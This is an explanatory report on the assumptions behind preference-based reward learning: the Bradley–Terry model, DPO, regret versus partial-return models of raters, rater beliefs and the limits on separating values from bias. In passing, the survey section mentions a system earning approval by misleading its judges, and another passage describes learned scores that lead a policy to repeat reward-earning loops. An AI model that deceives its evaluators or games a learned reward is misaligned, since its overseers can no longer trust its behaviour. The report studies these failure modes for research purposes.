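# What preference-based reward learning assumes about raters, preferences and reward scores, and where those assumptions fail

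## What does preference-based reward learning do, and what does it take for granted?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human comparisons. People look at two outputs of a system, such as two answers to the same question, and say which is better. Developers fit a statistical model that predicts these choices by giving each output a numerical score, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the general term for training by trial, error and reward. Preference-based methods are attractive because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce or define. For example, most people can say which of two refusals is more tactful, even though nobody has a formula for writing a tactful one.

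*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. It is hard to write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand, but about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do one. The method is now used mainly on language models, which write text by predicting one fragment at a time.

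### Collecting comparisons and fitting a score

The standard pipeline for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 hired contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result was the base policy. A policy is the system being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt, and the base policy is the policy before any training on reward.

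The contractors then worked as raters, ranking between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The team broke every ranking into pairs, and each pair yielded a preference label, which is a record that a rater put one output above another. A ranking of nine answers yielded 36 labels.

From these labels the team fitted a reward model: a second language model, with its last layer replaced so that it produces one number for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning contests into ratings. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The formula is

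P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Put differently, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater picks one output over the other. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Only gaps count. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so developers fix the zero point by convention.

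Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B. If the model gives A and B the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A one point higher, the loss falls to 0.58. If it scores A three points higher, the loss rises to 0.86, because the model then assigns a very low probability to the choice that 27 raters made. The loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1.

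A more general version has a place for the quality of the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater almost never picks the worse output. The plain formula sets β to 1 for every rater. This is mainly a choice of units, because the labels determine only the product of β and the gap in value between the two outputs. The formula also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap widens, but people keep pressing the wrong button at some steady rate. To account for this,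 Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

Reward modelling also has much less data per answer than chess ratings have per player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares it with a public arena in which people vote between chatbots. In that arena, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. An answer in a reward-modelling dataset is typically compared only once. Its score therefore depends mostly on how closely it resembles other answers in the neural network's representation, and only slightly on anyone's judgement of it.

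### Training the policy on the score

The last step trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from the base policy. Formally, developers look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the base policy and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number η is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. (Many papers write the penalty's coefficient as β; here β belongs to raters.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a brake the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

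This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

π′(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into (1/η) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π′)]. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best available policy is π′ itself: the base policy, with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward. Z is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it in practice, which is why developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning, in small steps.

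Because of the exponential, training can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the policy. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is one point higher. At η = 1, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. At η = 5, it gives A more than 99% of the time.

The procedure works, at least in the raters' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, the raters preferred its answers 85% of the time.

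Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = (1/η) × log(π′(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/η) × log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves a Bradley–Terry formula containing only the trained policy and the base policy, which developers can fit directly to the labels without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model", and anyone who uses it still assumes that each output has one hidden score and that raters' choices follow the gaps between scores.

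### What a 73% preference can mean

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose A over B, and the reward model represents this as a gap of 1 between their scores. But the same count could come from one hesitant rater who leans towards A and picks it 73 times in 100, or from a hundred such raters answering once each. It could also come from a population in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% just as firmly prefer B. Or 46% of raters might know that A is better while the other 54% guess at random, with half of them choosing A and bringing the total to 73%.

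More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the net lean, here 73% − 27% = 46%. The share of raters with no view could be anywhere from zero to 100% − 46% = 54%, and the amount of firm disagreement could also vary widely, without changing the observed percentage. Their proof assumes that raters with no view are equally likely to pick either answer. If their guesses lean one way, as they would if people tended to pick whichever answer came first, the labels reveal even less.

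Other questions would separate the cases. The table follows from their formulas, on the supposition that a guesser guesses afresh each time.

| Behind the 73% | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives two answers | Raters who would take a "can't say" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater leans to A, 73 to 27 | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 73% firmly for A, 27% firmly for B | 39% | 0% | 0% |
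| 46% firmly for A, 54% guessing | 39% | 27% | 54% |

The developer should respond differently in each case. If raters are hesitant, it makes sense to average out the noise and train towards A. If they are firmly split, the same training at η = 5 almost always gives 27% of people an answer they reject, and it might be better to let the system answer different people differently. If they are guessing, it makes sense to find raters who know the answer. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues partly addressed guessing by letting raters call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the dataset. This protects the fit from some guesses, but removing the pair also discards the information that a rater could not judge it.

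Disagreement on this scale is common. The raters of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that would correspond to about 84% of raters choosing the same answer, not 73%. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%. This suggests that their disagreements came more from hesitation and oversight than from conflicting firm views, although colleagues also give way to each other in discussion.

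The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with both readings. Sun and colleagues derive it from raters who always judge the same way, each with a fixed personal bias, and whose biases vary across raters according to a particular bell-like curve. They note that it can also be derived by putting the randomness inside each act of comparison. A good fit to the labels is therefore no evidence about which kind of rater produced them.

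### Five premises

For the method to deliver what its users want from it, five things have to hold.

1. Raters hold a preference between the two outputs, so that the label records something other than a guess.
2. Raters choose the better output more often the larger the gap between the two.
3. One score can represent all raters and all pairs.
4. The preference stays the same later, and the system does not alter it.
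5. Raising the learned score raises what the designers intended.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which links score gaps to choices, is the one assumption that everybody states. The assumption of a single score is implicit in the notation, since r(A) doesn't indicate who is judging. Liu and colleagues note that under the standard formula, all raters share one preference mechanism. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

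The reward r(A) also does not depend on time. Developers collect labels in one month and train in another, and people may then use the released system for a year or more. In that time, the system may change what they like.

The last premise plays no part in fitting the reward model, and it can be false even if the model fits the raters perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications to language, warns that if the raters who trained a model also evaluate it, a good result shows that the model fits their judgments but not whether those judgments capture what matters. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about. They therefore knowingly optimised a score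 for something a little different from their goal. The section on overoptimisation below discusses how far such a score can be optimised before results on the actual goal get worse.

### Where the premises came from

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the parts of preference-based reward learning to several fields that predate language models. It also draws a distinction that is useful throughout this report: an *assumption* is an explicit premise with a theoretical literature behind it, while a *presumption* is an implicit premise that practitioners adopted because the method needed it.

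The formula came from the study of paired comparisons. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled a choice between two things as a comparison of two impressions that fluctuate with Gaussian noise. The Bradley–Terry version uses a slightly different curve, which is easier to handle. The idea of a single number came from utility theory. Lambert and colleagues trace it from the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's work on belief and choice, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant alternatives, then a single utility function represents them, and rational choice maximises its average. Maximising such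 a number step by step came from control theory and Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, where an engineer specifies the reward, such as using as little energy as possible, and it stays fixed.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a scalar reward, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions are met, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and can be circular at high complexity. This is a strong claim, and the evidence for its parts varies. A simpler problem would remain even if every condition held, because the theorem concerns one person's preferences and a reward model pools those of many people.

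Von Neumann and Morgenstern also measure the size of a gap by the gambles a person would accept, whereas Bradley–Terry measures it by how often raters disagree. A 73% majority about the wording of a greeting and a 73% majority about a piece of medical advice both produce a gap of 1, even if much more is at stake in the medical advice. Lambert and colleagues raise a similar problem when they ask how a dataset equates judgments about healthcare with judgments about food.

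Three of the five premises are classed as assumptions: that preferences exist, that someone can measure them, and that more reward means better behaviour. Each has been studied, though mostly for single agents or machines with stated goals. The other two are classed as presumptions: that one model can represent many users, and that shifts over time and context do no harm. Nobody had to argue for these two because the question never came up in control theory.

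*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) became a standard list of complaints about RLHF. It sorts problems by stage (human feedback, reward model, policy) and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. A problem is fundamental if nobody could fully solve it without moving away from RLHF. Mistakes that raters make from haste or boredom count as tractable. People's inability to judge very hard tasks counts as fundamental, and so does the fact that a system can earn approval by misleading its judges. Casper, Davies and colleagues concede that the distinction isn't sharp. Their list dates from a period when RLHF was the main way to finish training a language model before release, which is no longer quite the case.

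### The role of preference data in 2026

Much training now uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one model was trained this way because every training prompt allowed an automatic check of correctness, so the developers could avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, says that preference tuning shapes a model's "taste" well but its correctness poorly, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The publisher Manning's introduction to Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF likewise describes the method as one component among several that mainly changes style, tone and format, though it also improves some benchmark results.

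Preference data now have a smaller role, but they are still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* for Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training material. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but trains against an existing open reward model instead of collecting new human labels. A team that does this saves a good deal of money, but it also takes on whatever the reward model's makers assumed about their raters, usually without being able to inspect those assumptions.

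Developers now use preference data largely for questions with no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. False assumptions are hardest to notice here, because there is no test suite to check the raters' judgments against. Outsiders also have little data to examine. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, puts a smallish contract for human comparisons at around $500,000 and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. For the latest models, it is unknown what share of the labels comes from people and what share from other AI systems.

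## What is a rater comparing when choosing between two outputs?

The rationality coefficient β represents how reliably raters pick the better output, but the formula doesn't specify what makes an output better to them. Someone who watches a reckless overtaking manoeuvre succeed can judge the result or the decision. One rater could judge the result and another the decision, both without error (β at infinity), and they could still give opposite labels. Until a developer specifies which quantity raters evaluate, assuming they are rational rules out almost no pattern of labels.

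The problem is most serious when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot or the first few steps of a long task. A clip starts in one situation and ends in another, and the rater doesn't see what happens next.

### Outcomes and decisions

Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers after them, assumed that raters add up the rewards inside each clip. This sum is the clip's partial return, and the model is

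P(rater picks A over B) = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that partial return describes people's preferences badly. In a game that deducts one point per step until the player reaches a goal, one clip might show the player taking two steps towards the goal and another might show two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, though nearly everyone would pick the first. In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall, and a second avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the model predicts a preference for the one about to crash.

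Their alternative is regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Write V\*(s) for the total reward that a perfect player would collect on average from situation s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for the same total if the player first takes action a and then plays perfectly. Then

regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A).

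Perfect play has a regret of 0, and any other play has more. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)], so regret depends partly on where the player ends up. The two steps away from the goal have a regret of 4 because the player wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them.

The models agree if chance plays no part and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites this equivalence to defend comparing whole runs instead of clips. The models differ most when chance is involved. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but a clip of someone buying one and winning has a high partial return. Knox and colleagues analyse a simpler version, in which the player can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and have an even chance of winning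 a prize or losing 10. On average, the bet loses half a point if the prize is 9 and gains half a point if it is 11. Raters who make no mistakes would choose as follows:

| Clips compared | Partial return, either prize | Regret, prize of 9 | Regret, prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that wins, or no bet | The win | No bet | The win |
| Bet that loses, or no bet | No bet | No bet | The losing bet |
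| Bet that wins, or bet that loses | The win | No preference | No preference |

None of these raters is making a mistake. But if they are judging decisions and the developer assumes they are comparing partial returns, the developer would conclude from the labels for a prize of 9 that winning is worse than getting nothing.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

The partial-return column is the same for both prizes, so a developer could not work out whether to take the bet even from an endless supply of these labels. The labels would be more informative if the raters made mistakes. At β = 1, a rater following partial return would wrongly pick "no bet" over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons when the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 when it is 11. With enough labels, the developer could work out the prize from the error rate, but only if the errors had exactly the assumed form.

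Knox and colleagues prove that partial return also has this identifiability problem in two cases, even when raters make errors. If a task can vary in length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 can change the best strategy from finishing as quickly as possible to never finishing. And if clips are one step long, the labels provide no information about the discount factor γ, the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later.

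Regret does not have these problems. Its lowest possible value is 0, which only perfect clips reach, so the clips at the top of the raters' ranking are the perfect ones, and they show the best action in every situation. The proof requires labels for every possible pair and raters who can recognise perfect play. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two partly because the second requirement is so demanding. However, regret labels never show that winning is better than losing, as the last row of the table illustrates. For this reason, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting both kinds of label.

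In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, regret described people's choices better than partial return, but neither model described them well. Online workers learned a delivery game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a point or two per move. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people. Guessing at random gives an average log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means the typical probability given to the choice a person actually made was about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret.

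The difference mattered more for what the system learned. With small sets of labels, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often, while with large sets both models did. But the researchers had added pairs of clips specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them. They had also taught participants the point values, so the experiment shows how people turn known rewards into labels, not how they form their own values.

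### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training based on partial return has worked even though partial return fits people so poorly. Training fits a score to each step so that the summed scores predict the labels. If the labels come from regret, this score is the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. The developer mistakes the score for a reward and trains a policy to maximise its total. The highest possible total is 0, which the policy can reach only by taking the best action every time, so the mistake does no harm if the scores are exact. It even speeds up training, because each step's score already includes the long-term consequences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*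 (2026) cites this result to justify using the partial-return method on regret-based labels.

Learned scores are never exact, however, and labels don't fix the zero point. If the scores come out slightly too high, some loop of actions may have a positive total, and the policy will repeat it forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will finish as soon as it can, even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared policies that treated the scores as reward with policies that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, reduces the bias but does not remove it.

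A score of this kind also depends on the environment in which raters gave their labels. Suppose they favour clips in which a robot picks up a key, because the key opens a door on the way to the goal. The learned score will be higher when the robot picks up a key, and a policy trained on it may keep collecting keys even after the door no longer has a lock.

For language models, the 2023 paper reinterprets the score without changing the computation. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation. The score would then depend on how well raters foresee where the conversation is going. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people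 judge unfinished reasoning this way, by imagining how it is likely to continue and what the alternatives were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two preference models makes little difference when raters compare single, complete answers, as they do in most language model training. The choice matters more for agents, whose raters may see only part of a long task.

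### What the rater believes about the agent

V\* is the value of a situation if the agent acts optimally from then on, but raters may not expect it to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters add to a clip's partial return the reward they expect to follow from its final situation, even if that expectation is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula. Under this formula, labels depend on both what a rater wants and what the rater expects to happen.

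Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study how raters' beliefs about an agent's ability affect their choices. In their model, raters judge each action by its advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff edge, and another shows it taking a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but far worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's choice depends on how well they expect the agent to drive. The ideal beliefs are those that lead raters to give the labels that produce the best policy training can reach. If labels are unlimited and free of error and the agent can learn to act perfectly, raters should imagine a perfect agent. Otherwise, they may do better to allow for its limits.

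Dandekar and colleagues also show that if a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, relative to the ideal beliefs, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. With γ = 0.9, that limit is ten times the rater's error. The result applies to error-free labels and agents that learn each situation separately, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks, where a mistake about one situation can affect behaviour in others.

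They then simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, varying how often it moved at random and how often raters believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, accurate beliefs led to an average score of 7.92, while believing that it moved at random half the time led to 3.47. When it did move at random half the time, accurate beliefs led to −7.36, and believing that it never did led to −8.45. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who believed it never did produced a better policy (3.11) than raters who knew the true rate (1.47).

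To test whether such beliefs affect real raters' choices, the team recruited 259 people to compare simulated driving clips. Some first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one, all showing legal driving. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash favoured caution more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did.

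Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The experiment therefore shows that two opposite videos can make raters' answers differ, but not that ordinary raters start with badly wrong beliefs. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, although participants who saw it wrote more critical comments about this particular car's skills.

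As a remedy, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the agent's current behaviour, and repeating this as training proceeds. They warn that a developer could use the same procedure to manipulate raters by hiding the agent's failures. Marklund and Van Roy are more hopeful about the labels themselves, because a learner can recover the goals of raters who follow Marklund and Van Roy's formula, whatever those raters believe about the future. The next section covers the general limits on separating what people want from how they choose.

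### What else the rater could have chosen

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the options the person rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

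In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a choice depends on every option available, so a wrong list of options can reverse the inference. In a simplified version of one of their cases, a robot has to infer whether a person likes or dislikes crossing lava. Each square of lava adds or subtracts one point of value, and β = 1. The person can take a route with three squares of lava or one with four, and takes the route with three. This choice favours "dislikes lava" by 2.7 to 1. If the robot instead uses a wrong list of options, with routes of no lava, one square or three, the same choice favours "likes lava" by 24 to 1, because the person seems to have picked the route with the most lava.

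Freedman and colleagues sorted errors about which options the person had into five classes and simulated each class 24 times. The median loss was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set of options often makes no difference to the robot's behaviour. The mean loss was highest in the class that allows full reversal, where the robot imagines a better option that the person never had and is unaware of some options the person did have. The mean loss in that class was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, while the next highest mean was 0.23.

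These experiments used demonstrations, in which nobody records the alternatives. A comparison puts both options on the screen, but a rater who reads only the opening of a long answer has not really considered that answer. Options that aren't on the screen also matter when raters judge by regret, which measures behaviour against the best alternative. A rater who doesn't know about a shortcut sees nothing wrong with the longer route, and a learner whose model includes the shortcut may wrongly infer that the rater prefers long routes.

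### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers could get raters to choose the way a formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of labels that an error-free version of each model predicts correctly, first without and then with the intervention.

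| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing raters the quantity worked for both models, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what developers are trying to learn. Training raters to use partial return had a large effect, even in a new game. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate, although untrained raters' choices already matched it fairly closely. Rewording the question significantly shifted labels only towards partial return. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to draw attention to where a path ends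 up instead moved people significantly towards judging decisions. The statistical tests treat each label as a separate observation, so with nine or ten people per group they probably overstate how certain these results are.

Closer conformity usually led to a better learned reward, with one exception. People trained in partial return for the same game followed it closely, but the system learned less from their labels than from those of untrained people. This was probably the identifiability problem described earlier, because the dataset had too few pairs in which one clip finished the task early. Learning improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

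Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training leaves people's underlying values alone and changes only how people express them. This is plausible in their game, where everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. But the trained groups were applying a rule they had been taught instead of reporting a preference. The partial-return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is arithmetic. Asked afterwards how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, this group averaged 4.2, against 6.3 in the regret group. Many people in the partial-return group evidently thought the rule they were applying often picked the wrong path.

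Some instruction is unavoidable, since every question directs raters' attention to something. Ouyang and colleagues likewise told their raters what to prioritize. A rule does little harm when it helps raters express a judgment they already hold, as regret seems to have done here. When raters disagree with the rule, their labels measure how well they followed it, and the developer needs another reason to believe the rule is right.

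## Can a rater's mistakes be told apart from what the rater wants?

A rater who prefers B but picks A by mistake produces the same label as a rater who prefers A. Random mistakes average out over many labels, but systematic mistakes, which push most raters the same way, do not. To correct for systematic mistakes, a developer has to know how much of the raters' choices comes from their values and how much from error.

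Researchers have mostly studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student wanted to submit on time and misjudged how long writing takes. But every row of this table fits what the student did equally well:

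| What the student wants | How the student plans |
|---|---|
| To submit on time | Underestimates how long writing takes |
| To finish even later | Overestimates how long writing takes |
| Each night of writing, for its own sake | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| To avoid each night of writing | Does whatever is least rewarding at that moment |
| Nothing | Does the same things whatever the goal |

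The choice of row affects what a helpful assistant would do. As Shah and colleagues point out, an assistant that thought the student enjoyed the long nights might delete the draft so the student could write it again.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R), which specifies an action for every situation.

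Suppose a planner p outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward R, so every reward fits the behaviour when paired with p, and behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. For example, watching a perfect agent in enough different environments narrows down its reward. With this ambiguity, whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

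Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, which are the last three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner p and the reward R. For any pair that fits, applying p to R produces π, so a program for π need only be slightly longer than a program for the pair. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to a program for π, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. For instance, the student who loves writing at night requires only a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, plus a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect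 seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a planner p and reward R from the pair with both negated. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so both pairs produce the same policy π, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. For example, a chess player who always finds the best move for winning may want to win and choose perfectly, or may want to lose and always choose the worst move for that goal.

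The results about absurd and mirrored pairs hold for any programming language in which these few operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They support this with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. The mirrored pair would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false.

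They conclude that the inference needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share many such assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. These goals are opposites, but her call is rational under either. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would usually show which goal she has, but only if the observer assumes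 that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

With preference labels, the planner is the rule that turns scores into choices, σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))). If you reverse the sign of β and of every score, the two minus signs cancel and every predicted choice stays the same. Therefore, no number of labels can show whether raters were picking the better answers or the worse ones.

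In practice, developers can defend the assumption that β is positive because they asked raters to pick the better answer. Comparisons therefore come with a normative assumption that ordinary behaviour lacks, since people going about daily life aren't answering such a question. This makes the most extreme form of the impossibility result much less of a worry for comparisons.

A subtler form remains. Suppose raters respond to an answer's value to them, v, plus a bias, b:

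P(rater picks A over B) = σ([v(A) + b(A)] − [v(B) + b(B)]).

Labels can reveal the sum v + b, but not how much of it is value and how much is bias. If 73% of raters choose an answer with headings over the same answer without them, the headings might be worth one point to these raters. They might also be worth nothing, with a bias of one point in their favour, or make the answer a point worse, with a bias of two points. All three possibilities predict the same labels, so collecting more labels can't tell them apart. Standard reward modelling assumes the first, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats every systematic tendency in the choices as value. A policy trained on the resulting score will add headings in all three cases.

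A developer needs information from outside the labels to separate what raters value from their biases. Position on the screen is an easy case because an answer isn't better for being on the left. The developer can randomise the order and subtract any remaining preference for the left. A preference for headings is harder to classify, because headings do improve some answers. The developer could give raters more time or consult experts, but this assumes that slower or more expert judgments are closer to what people want. That is often reasonable, but the developer can't confirm it from the original labels.

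### The cost of a slightly wrong model

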